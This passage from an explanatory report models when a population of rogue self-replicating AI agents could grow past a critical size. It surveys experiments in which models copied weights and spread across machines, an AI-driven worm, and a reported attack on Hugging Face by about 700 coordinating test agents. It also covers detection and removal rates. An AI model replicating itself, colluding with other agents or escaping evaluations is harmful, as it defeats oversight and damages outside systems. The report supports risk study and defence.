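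These figures are the capacity needed to stop growth, and shrinking the population takes more. With a capacity of 210, a population of 2,000 takes about 52 weeks to fall below 662, where the original team can take over. With 250 it takes about 21 weeks, and with 400 less than eight. The larger teams also use less extra capacity overall. Multiplying the extra capacity by the number of weeks it is needed gives totals of about 5,700, 3,100 and 2,300. The total is highest for the barely sufficient response because the population shrinks so slowly at first.

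A single mass shutdown could also bring the population back below the threshold, but it would have to eliminate at least 67% of the units in a population of 2,000, or 87% in a population of 5,000. A smaller shutdown would only delay runaway growth unless it also changed the conditions, for instance by closing the route through which agents gained computers.

### Slowing recovery as a warning

Because getting back across the threshold is so hard, defenders would like to know when they are approaching it. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) says that tipping points are extremely difficult to predict, but that research in several fields suggests there are generic warning signs. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it nears a fold.

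It follows directly from the growth curve. Near the low equilibrium, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate equal to the downward slope of the curve. Its recovery time, the time it takes to shrink to about a third of its size, is therefore

1/[SH/(H + N)² − g].

At the fold the slope is zero and the recovery time becomes infinite.

| g | Low equilibrium | Recovery time in weeks | Critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
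| 0.08 | 38 | 11 | 662 |
| 0.12 | 74 | 31 | 226 |
| 0.127 | 103 | 95 | 153 |

Between the first row and the last, the population less than triples while the recovery time rises almost ninefold, so recovery time is the more sensitive sign. Defenders could measure it after a sweep removes part of the population, by timing how long the population takes to return to normal. They could also look for signs of slower recovery in ordinary fluctuations, which become larger and last longer. In the example, if gains and losses are independent, the typical fluctuation grows from about 11 units at g = 0.08 to 25 at g = 0.12.

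The method has worked in a real ecosystem. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored an undisturbed neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. Unlike the researchers, defenders against rogue agents would probably not know what was driving the change or have an undisturbed system for comparison.

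### False alarms and missed ones

Slow recovery doesn't prove that a critical size exists, since SIS infections and populations of independent agents also recover slowly near their thresholds. A false alarm could also occur if a security team falls behind, because slower removals make disturbances last longer even though the agents haven't improved.

The data would be noisy as well. The correlation between fluctuations in consecutive weeks is about 0.91 at g = 0.08 and about 0.97 at g = 0.12. Even with a year of perfect weekly counts, an estimate of the first figure would have a standard error of about 0.06, as large as the difference between the two. By the usual approximation, an alarm set halfway between them would go off in roughly three out of ten years when nothing had changed, and would miss a rise to g = 0.12 about one time in five. Counting more often would help little, because the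 fluctuations last for months.

*Just Before Collapse* (Kloor, 2009) quotes Scheffer and colleagues as saying that researchers may be able to discover thresholds in systems where they can observe repeated transitions, such as lakes. If defenders could observe repeated takeoffs of rogue agents, they could use that experience to decide what level should trigger an alarm. Nobody has yet observed such a takeoff, so they would have to choose the level from a model.

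Some crossings give no warning. According to *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010), predictability depends on the cause of a population's decline, and critical slowing down should occur only where deteriorating conditions lead to a bifurcation. Ashwin and colleagues likewise see no reason to expect the usual signals before tipping caused by noise or fast change, because neither requires a loss of stability. They think some cases of steady, fast change might still be predictable by similar methods.

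Recovery doesn't slow before a sudden release either, or before a new model doubles g overnight. AI capability often rises in such steps because companies publish new models at intervals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* expects monitoring to help developers and policymakers prepare interventions, but they would have to prepare before a step change happened. Testing a new model before publication and estimating g from the results would give more notice than watching the agents already at large.

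Monitoring also depends on which units defenders can see. If they reliably detect a third of all units, the measured recovery time is still correct, because the visible third rises and falls with the rest. Monitoring fails when the hidden units run under different conditions. Suppose five agents run where defenders can't see them and grow at 8% a week. After a year there are about 320 of them, while the population defenders can see remains near 38 and recovers from every disturbance in the usual 11 weeks.

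## What experiments and incidents say about the quantities in the models

The models need numbers for how often an attempt succeeds, how many units a success adds, how much collaboration helps, how quickly the population loses units and how many arrive from outside. By October 2026, researchers had measured the success rate several times, almost always on targets with few or no defences. They knew far less about the loss rate, which matters just as much.

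### Success per attempt

Early work by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested simple agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to acquire resources, make copies of themselves and cope with new challenges. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, April 2025) split replication into 86 tasks in 20 families and tested five leading models on them. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so for nine families.

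That standard is generous, since an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time meets it if its tries are independent. The models could start new instances with cloud providers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep a deployment running. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

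Air and colleagues' tests of May 2026 joined the steps together. The improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came from the later steps:

| Share of runs without a refusal in which the agent… | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| took full control of the target | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| copied the model's weights to it | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| started the copied model | 11% | 70% | 94% |
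| got a response from it | 6% | 16% | 81% |

Even the oldest of these models could break into the easy target, but the newer ones were better at installing a large model and getting it to run. On well-defended machines, breaking in might become the limiting step again. The samples are also small. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 65% to 90%.

Unlike Claude, which was installing someone else's model, Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights. Qwen is a public model that runs on a single graphics processor, and it succeeded in 33% of the runs it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started it once, and it spread through three more machines in turn, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. They then stopped the experiment. The first two copies each made another copy, so this was reproduction in the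 sense the growth models require.

The agents' willingness to attempt the task varied as much as their skill. A larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time on the first target, never on the second and 78% of the time on the third. With refusals counted as failures, it succeeded 7%, 9% and 1% of the time. How often agents would attempt replication unprompted is unknown. Air and colleagues note that UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although some models have tried to replicate in other researchers' tests when the situation gave them a reason to.

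Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested something closer to a growing population. They built a worm driven by a small public model and ran it fifteen times in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time. On average the worm installed working agents on 20.4 machines, and in two runs it reached a seventh generation.

It identified the right vulnerability in 82% of attempts, gained administrator access in 44%, and installed a working agent on 88% of the machines it had taken over. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in *Import AI 467* that about 37% of attacks succeed overall. That estimate uses an access rate of about 53%, which gives every machine equal weight even though the difficult ones took many failed attempts. Using the 44% figure instead gives an overall rate of 39% if that figure already counts attempts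 that failed to identify the vulnerability, or 32% if it doesn't.

The conditions favoured the worm, because every machine had at least one planted vulnerability and could reach every other machine, and none ran security software. Guan and colleagues say their results don't show whether the worm could find scarce targets in a well-protected network or survive active defenders. The worm also gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three extra machines with vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training, which suggests that new vulnerabilities could replenish the supply of targets.

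Anthropic's study of 12 October 2026 examined whether replicating agents could run on cheap household devices. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual tasks but could not reliably complete the whole process. The much larger GLM-5.2 could complete it reliably. Anthropic expects small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), Anthropic calls its test an "upper bound on real-world success" because the researchers had made the break-in step trivial.

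The study also suggests that it may be wrong to assume a constant success rate. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that when a model with nine billion parameters passed notes to its successors, the share of devices it set up successfully rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. If such notes also helped agents complete the whole process, q would rise with the population's experience instead of its size. A population could then cross the single-unit threshold while it was still small.

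### How many units a success adds

In Air and colleagues' tests, each agent had one target, so a success added one unit. No published experiment has measured κ for a group, which would require testing whether one discovery lets a hundred agents each add another. The agents in the Toronto-led worm shared what they found, and different agents retried the difficult machines until one of them succeeded. But the headline results don't separate the benefit of sharing from the effect of more attempts.

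The worm's growth also did not speed up as its numbers rose. The average number of machines it occupied increased roughly linearly at first, then more slowly as it ran out of easy targets. It took about five days to reach half the network, or about three machines a day. Independent agents with unlimited targets would have grown exponentially. The network had only 33 machines, so a shortage of targets could have hidden any gain from size.

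Even the number of units is debatable. Guan and colleagues designated only five of the 33 machines as hosts with a graphics processor, and agents on the others relied on other machines for their reasoning. In the main runs, a shared pool of processors did all the reasoning. If an agent counts as part of the system that does its reasoning, 20 occupied machines might contain only a few units. In a separate test with real processors attached, the worm installed both the agent and the language model in 69% of 32 attempts.

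Household devices widen the gap between the number of machines and the number of units. A single Android TV box had too little memory for Google's Gemma 4 26B, so Anthropic spread one copy across fifteen boxes. At that ratio, a count of infected devices would overstate N fifteenfold, and two million devices would hold about 133,000 copies. Centrum.cz gives the same figure for a fleet as large as Kimwolf, a botnet that infected cheap Android devices. Together, those copies would have at most the computing power of about 40 Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip.

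Agents running on TV boxes would also be slow. Freedom Bunker puts the fifteen boxes' output at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or about 34,000 a day. According to Centrum.cz, preparing a new device took a smaller model 28 to 51 hours and a larger one 71 to 150 hours. One agent working on one device at a time could therefore complete between one and six set-ups a week, even if it found targets instantly. The earlier examples assumed one attempt a week, which is plausible for TV boxes but far too slow for the servers in Air and colleagues' tests, where a replication took less than an hour.

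Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who studies botnets, disputes that Anthropic's system replicated itself. He said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that a real AI botnet would more likely put a small coordination tool on each device and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network. Such devices would not count as units, so the population could grow only as fast as it gained machines able to run the planning model.

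Other experts disagreed about how worrying the study was. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", in remarks that Geo News (2026) published. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver thought that a system with no central service could be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University considered the scenario reasonable to study but warned against treating it as a prediction. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have expected serious danger around the summer of 2027, slightly later than Anthropic does. None of them disputed the measured success rates, but they disagreed about what those rates imply for real devices with owners.

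### Gain from collaboration

Crawley and Tanaka estimated β, which determines how quickly a group's failure rate falls as the group grows, from OpenAI's published results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents at five levels of reasoning effort on two benchmarks. Agents had to exploit software flaws that were already public in SEC-Bench Pro, and find information that is hard to locate on the web in BrowseComp.

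| Reasoning effort | β on SEC-Bench Pro | β on BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.025 | 0.328 |
| Medium | 0.044 | 0.214 |
| High | 0.043 | 0.155 |
| Extra high | 0.027 | 0.157 |
| Maximum | 0.069 | 0.113 |

The fitted curves imply that sixteen agents fail between 7% and 17% less often than one on SEC-Bench Pro, and between 27% and 60% less often on BrowseComp. The critical size depends heavily on which task is more like adding a rogue unit. In the earlier example, even the smallest BrowseComp reduction would lower the critical size from 463 to about 45.

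Each β is fitted to three data points. The single-agent result fixes the start of the curve, so only the other two test its shape. OpenAI published neither the number of trials nor standard errors. In nine of the ten cases the typical error of the fit is at most 1.7 percentage points, but some of the effects are not much larger. For example, if a single agent succeeded half the time and β were 0.025, using sixteen agents would add only 3.3 percentage points.

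Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the results don't contradict their model. Many other curves could pass near the same points and give very different predictions for larger groups. A curve that flattened after sixteen agents would imply that the population in the example never grows, however large it is.

The groups also did less work per agent as they grew. According to the fitted trends, sixteen agents produced about 4.5 times as much text as one on SEC-Bench Pro and about 7.4 times as much on BrowseComp. The rest of the possible gain may have been wasted, or the agents may have stopped once one of them had an answer. The published totals are not enough to tell which happened.

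Collaboration also requires compatible goals. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of one Claude model with competing objectives worked on the same software and attacked each other. A rogue population whose members had picked up different goals might therefore get no benefit from being larger, or be worse off, even if they all ran the same model.

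### Recruitment in the Hugging Face incident

The largest known group of misbehaving agents formed in July 2026, when OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on a hacking test in environments meant to be isolated from each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and further vulnerabilities to get into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

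As far as anyone has reported, the attackers recruited existing agents but did not create new ones. OpenAI had started the agents for its test and supplied their computing power. The number of attackers grew because agents that were already running joined in, so it could not have exceeded about 1,200. About 57% of the agents on the board joined, which gives one estimate of how readily agents join an attack. The incident gives no estimate of how many new agents an attack can add, and none of friction, since the agents didn't have to pay for or steal the resources they ran on.

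Even the 57% may not apply elsewhere. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that the agents did what their training had rewarded, including communicating with each other, and that security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne blames negligence. If they are right, agents with different training or better isolation might join much less often.

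The incident can't reveal a critical size either, because it happened once, with one group of agents. The mean-field model of the incident, described earlier, showed almost no sign of a critical size, but it fitted the events poorly.

### Losses

Nobody has published a loss rate for rogue AI agents. The replication experiments had no defenders, and the hardware they supplied would not disappear when a budget ran out. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If detection were equally likely every day, defenders would find about 38% of the remaining undetected intrusions each week. The real removal rate would be lower, because the median leaves out intrusions that nobody notices, and removal takes more time after detection.

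Botnets provide longer records. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a 2017 study that Bailey co-wrote, found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices, mainly cameras and routers, in its first 20 hours, then settled at between 200,000 and 300,000. The SIS model predicts roughly this pattern, with fast growth from a small start until clean-up balances new infections, and the Mirai record shows no sign of a critical size.

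iXBT's *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) reports that defenders cleaned up 92% of Mirai in 14 days. That figure actually comes from a trial in which a Dutch internet provider quarantined infected customers, so it doesn't describe the whole botnet. At a constant rate, it means a loss of about 72% a week. More than half the infections among customers whom nobody had notified also disappeared in the same period, probably because restarting a device erases Mirai. In the models' terms, much of the loss was friction.

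Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers from 2008, lasted much longer. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in 2015 that nearly a million machines still carried it, six years after defenders had seized the domain names its operators used to send commands. The operators had abandoned it by then. The number of infected machines can therefore stay high long after a botnet's operators have stopped using it, which is another reason to count running agents instead.

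These figures are a poor guide to an AI population's losses and could be too high or too low. Mirai was a small program that began to spread almost at once, whereas an AI agent on a cheap device might need days to prepare its successor. At the loss rate in the Dutch trial, about 68% of devices would last through a 51-hour set-up, but only about 32% would last through one of 150 hours. A slow replicator could therefore lose most of its new devices before they did anything useful.

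The Mirai botnet's creators had to adapt it by hand to each new type of device, whereas an AI agent might adapt itself. Defenders took over Conficker through its central control system, but Anthropic expects a network of AI replicators to have no such weak point. An agent that ran on rented servers would also face losses from unpaid bills and closed accounts, which botnet data can't help estimate.

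### Removal capacity

The capacity-limited model also needs values for S, the maximum removal rate, and H, the population size at which defenders reach half that rate. To estimate them, researchers would need weekly counts of the rogue population and of the units removed, at several population sizes, and no such data exist for AI agents.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much removal depends on where agents run. OpenAI controlled the computers running all 1,200 agents, so it could stop them all with one decision. The delay was in finding out who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, according to its technical report. Axios reports that the safeguards on American AI models hindered Hugging Face's investigation, so the company used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack.

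Agents on household devices would be harder to remove, because the devices belong to different people. Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify infected customers and restrict them to a short list of safe websites. The removal rate could stay proportional to the number of agents if providers automated this, but staffing would limit the removal rate if each customer had to phone a help desk to get back online. Anthropic also points to Britain's ban on easily guessed default passwords, which would reduce the supply of targets without removing any agents.

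### Inflow

Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that in July 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had hacked outside organisations. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth. The review's rate of about one incident in 47,000 runs is the only published rate that resembles σ.

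At that rate, a company would need about 188,000 runs a week to produce the four escapes a week in the earlier examples. But that calculation counts each incident as a new rogue unit, and there is no public evidence that any of these agents kept running outside Anthropic's control. Counting only agents that did, the review found an inflow of zero.

Three cases are also too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Even if they were independent, the rate could be anywhere from about one in 230,000 runs to one in 16,000, and they probably weren't. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A mistake like this exposes every run in that environment at once. Escapes would then come in bursts, and in the models a burst can carry a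 population past a critical size even if the average inflow is low.

Anthropic's figure also leaves out other sources of inflow, such as criminals who might release replicating agents deliberately. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals with AI agents than about AI that acts on its own.

### Two earlier forecasts

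METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. The agents might earn money through online scams and spend it on computing power, spread across many hidden sites that the authorities would struggle to shut down. The paper argued that there might be enough money and hardware to support a large population, but it did not measure how much agents earned or how quickly they lost what they had.

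It is still unclear how many computers could run a rogue AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Gulf News in September 2026 that an AI takeover of the internet was unrealistic because the smartest models need huge data centres. The models that copied themselves in Air and colleagues' tests were much smaller, and Guan and colleagues say that processors of the kinds their worm needs have shipped in the millions. Both claims can be true, because a population of rogue AIs might find plenty of computers that can run weak agents but very few that can run strong ones.

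The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a speculative scenario, describes about 100,000 rogue instances running by November 2026. Public evidence up to mid-October 2026 showed nothing close to that scale. The largest known group was the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, and those agents ran on OpenAI's computers. The worms that reproduced stayed inside test networks. Centrum.cz notes that even Anthropic has not publicly demonstrated a replicator that spreads between real consumer devices in ordinary use.

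This absence is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because an undetected population would not appear in the public record. Growing from one unit to 100,000 also takes about 17 doublings, so a population that started in mid-October would have to double roughly every three days to reach that number by the end of November. Anthropic describes a replicator that doubles in days as slow. The tests give better grounds for doubting the scenario's timing, because no public model small enough for cheap devices had yet completed Anthropic's full sequence. The smaller models that did replicate elsewhere needed data-centre processors and easy targets.

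### Testing larger populations

Companies already run far larger groups of agents than they have tested for this risk. Most existing safety tests of agent groups, including one by Microsoft with more than a hundred agents, keep the number of agents fixed. Crawley and Tanaka propose "ecological red teaming" as one of two remedies. It would test whether the number of agents could grow by measuring how success changes with group size, how many new agents the captured resources can support, and how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised agents.

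A company would use these measurements for population pacing, the gradual increase in numbers described earlier. It would keep its deployments below the latest estimate of the critical size.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on which group sizes are compared. In the earlier example, groups of 16 succeed 10% of the time, and distinguishing them from groups of 32 would take about 1,700 trials at each size. Groups of 256 should succeed about 18% of the time, so distinguishing them from groups of 16 would take about 140 trials at each size. This second comparison would use fewer than half as many agents in total, despite the larger groups. Both 16 and 256 are below the critical size of 463, so testers would not have to assemble a population that could grow by itself.

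Detecting a gain is easier than locating the threshold. The estimated critical size would be about 170 if the groups of 256 scored one standard error above the expected 18%, and about 4,600 if they scored one standard error below it. A company could narrow this range with more trials, but it would still be extrapolating from 256 agents to the size that matters.

Researchers could also estimate removal capacity in a controlled test by having a real security team defend the test network against rogue populations of several sizes. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network, and others could add defenders to it. But researchers cannot use such a test to measure what fraction of the world's computers are vulnerable, how long a stolen account stays usable, or how many agents elsewhere would join if asked. Those numbers depend on the outside world, and measuring them directly would require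 releasing the agents.

The tests are also risky. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's incidents all began in safety or capability evaluations, so an evaluation with thousands of agents could cause the sudden release that pacing is supposed to prevent. Guan and colleagues put the controls that contained their worm outside its virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them. It had rewritten its own code several times after an attempt failed.
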